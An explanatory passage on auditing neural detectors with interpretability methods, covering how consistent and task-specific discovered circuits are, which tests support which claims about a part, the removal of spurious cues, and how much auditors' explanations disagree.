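The study tested five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated the importance of every part and kept the top 10%. The parts kept on at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. The researchers then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They ran the experiment with heads and MLP layers as the parts, and again with individual MLP neurons, using two methods of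 estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit rather than another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

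Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. For most tasks, deleting the circuit did more damage than deleting the same number and kind of parts at random, so it would pass the usual control. But deleting another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as deleting the task's own. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP layers, which may do work that every task requires. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

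The choice of method also affected which components appeared in a circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. An auditor who reports that a set of heads handles a forbidden cue should therefore try a second method and check how much deleting those heads damages an unrelated task.

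### What each claim requires

Even when deleting a part has a larger effect than deleting random parts, that doesn't prove the part carries the cue either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* zeroed 12 selected neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities. The margin fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other questions had no effect, because these neurons are about equally active on every question. The model depends on their steady activity, which doesn't identify the particular city.

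The method used to find a suspect part also needs a check, since some head will always have the most concentrated attention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to a network of the same design with random weights. If that network has a head that stands out just as much, the auditor can't learn anything from the finding about what training produced.

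| Claim | Test it requires | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| This part contributes to the score | Ablate it and compare the change in score with that for many random parts of the same kind and depth | The part's attention pattern, or a probe that can read the cue from it |
| This part carries the cue | Patch it between inputs that differ only in the cue, or check that deleting it reduces the cue effect | A drop in the score after zeroing |
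| The detector needs this part | Ablate it with several realistic replacement values and count the changed decisions or lost accuracy on stated inputs | A large contribution to the score |
| Several parts carry the cue redundantly | Show that the cue affects the score, that the effect largely survives each single deletion, and that a joint deletion removes it | A single deletion that changes nothing |
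| The detector uses this cue | Add or remove the cue in the input and compare the effect with that of a similar edit elsewhere | A part that responds to the cue |
| The detector does not use this cue | Run the same test on enough inputs to bound the effect, including close decisions, with a positive control | Any number of deletions that change nothing |
| This set of parts is the explanation | Search for other sets that pass the same tests, using other methods and settings | One set that is sufficient |

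Even the best evidence that a detector does not use a cue covers only the edits and inputs the auditor tried. A cue that matters only in combination with another, as in the exclusive-or, may raise some scores and lower others by the same amount, so the auditor should look at changes on individual inputs as well as the average.

### Removing a spurious cue

Deleting the parts that visibly respond to a spurious cue may remove only some of its influence. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on birds in the unusual setting. Accuracy in the worst group was 22.4% before any deletion. The paper tested deleting selected features at each of 12 layers with three kinds of autoencoder. The best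 of these 36 attempts raised accuracy in the worst group to 36.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, and fourteen made no difference. Deleting random features changed the figure by about 0.3 points at most, so some of the selected features did matter.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi recommend training on X-rays without text, though they haven't tested it. This would work no matter how many parts of the detector might otherwise have represented the text. But a detector trained this way could still learn other signs of the hospital, such as how its scanner's images look.

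After any repair, the auditor should measure the cue effect again. The refit check can also show whether the cue is still readable. A successful repair can lower accuracy on images from the original hospital, because the text helped predict the diagnosis there. Accuracy on images from a hospital with different stamps is a better test.

### A short list as the reason for a decision

Some detectors present their top few features as the reason for a verdict. Even when this list accurately describes the largest contributions, it can mislead the person affected. In the peer-review example from Dugan and colleagues, removing the top feature, which responds to words like "innovative", did not change the verdict. A reviewer who took the list as the reason and removed those words could easily be flagged again. It would be more informative to also report the margin and the number of features that would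 have to be removed to change the verdict.

A list of important components compiled over many inputs is a poor guide to which components matter on any one input. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, a task's circuit of neurons typically included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered most on a given input.

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including their general logic, and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of their main elements. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent auditors would file the same account, using name completion in GPT-2 small as the test case. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, varying the search method, the replacement values, the measure of performance and four other choices. Fixed code turned each resulting circuit into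 a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many parts are involved.

Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. When Mahale left the number of parts out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%.

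*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation, which would make some differences between circuits harmless. Mahale's circuits don't seem to be an example, because the sets of sentences they got right overlapped barely more than chance would predict.

Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if it holds across a stated share of defensible settings. The most lenient threshold tested was 80%. The result depends on which settings count as defensible. Mahale weighted them all equally, and one of the four performance measures produced 52% of the statements. An auditor with good reasons to prefer particular settings might see less disagreement, but would have to state those reasons in the filing.
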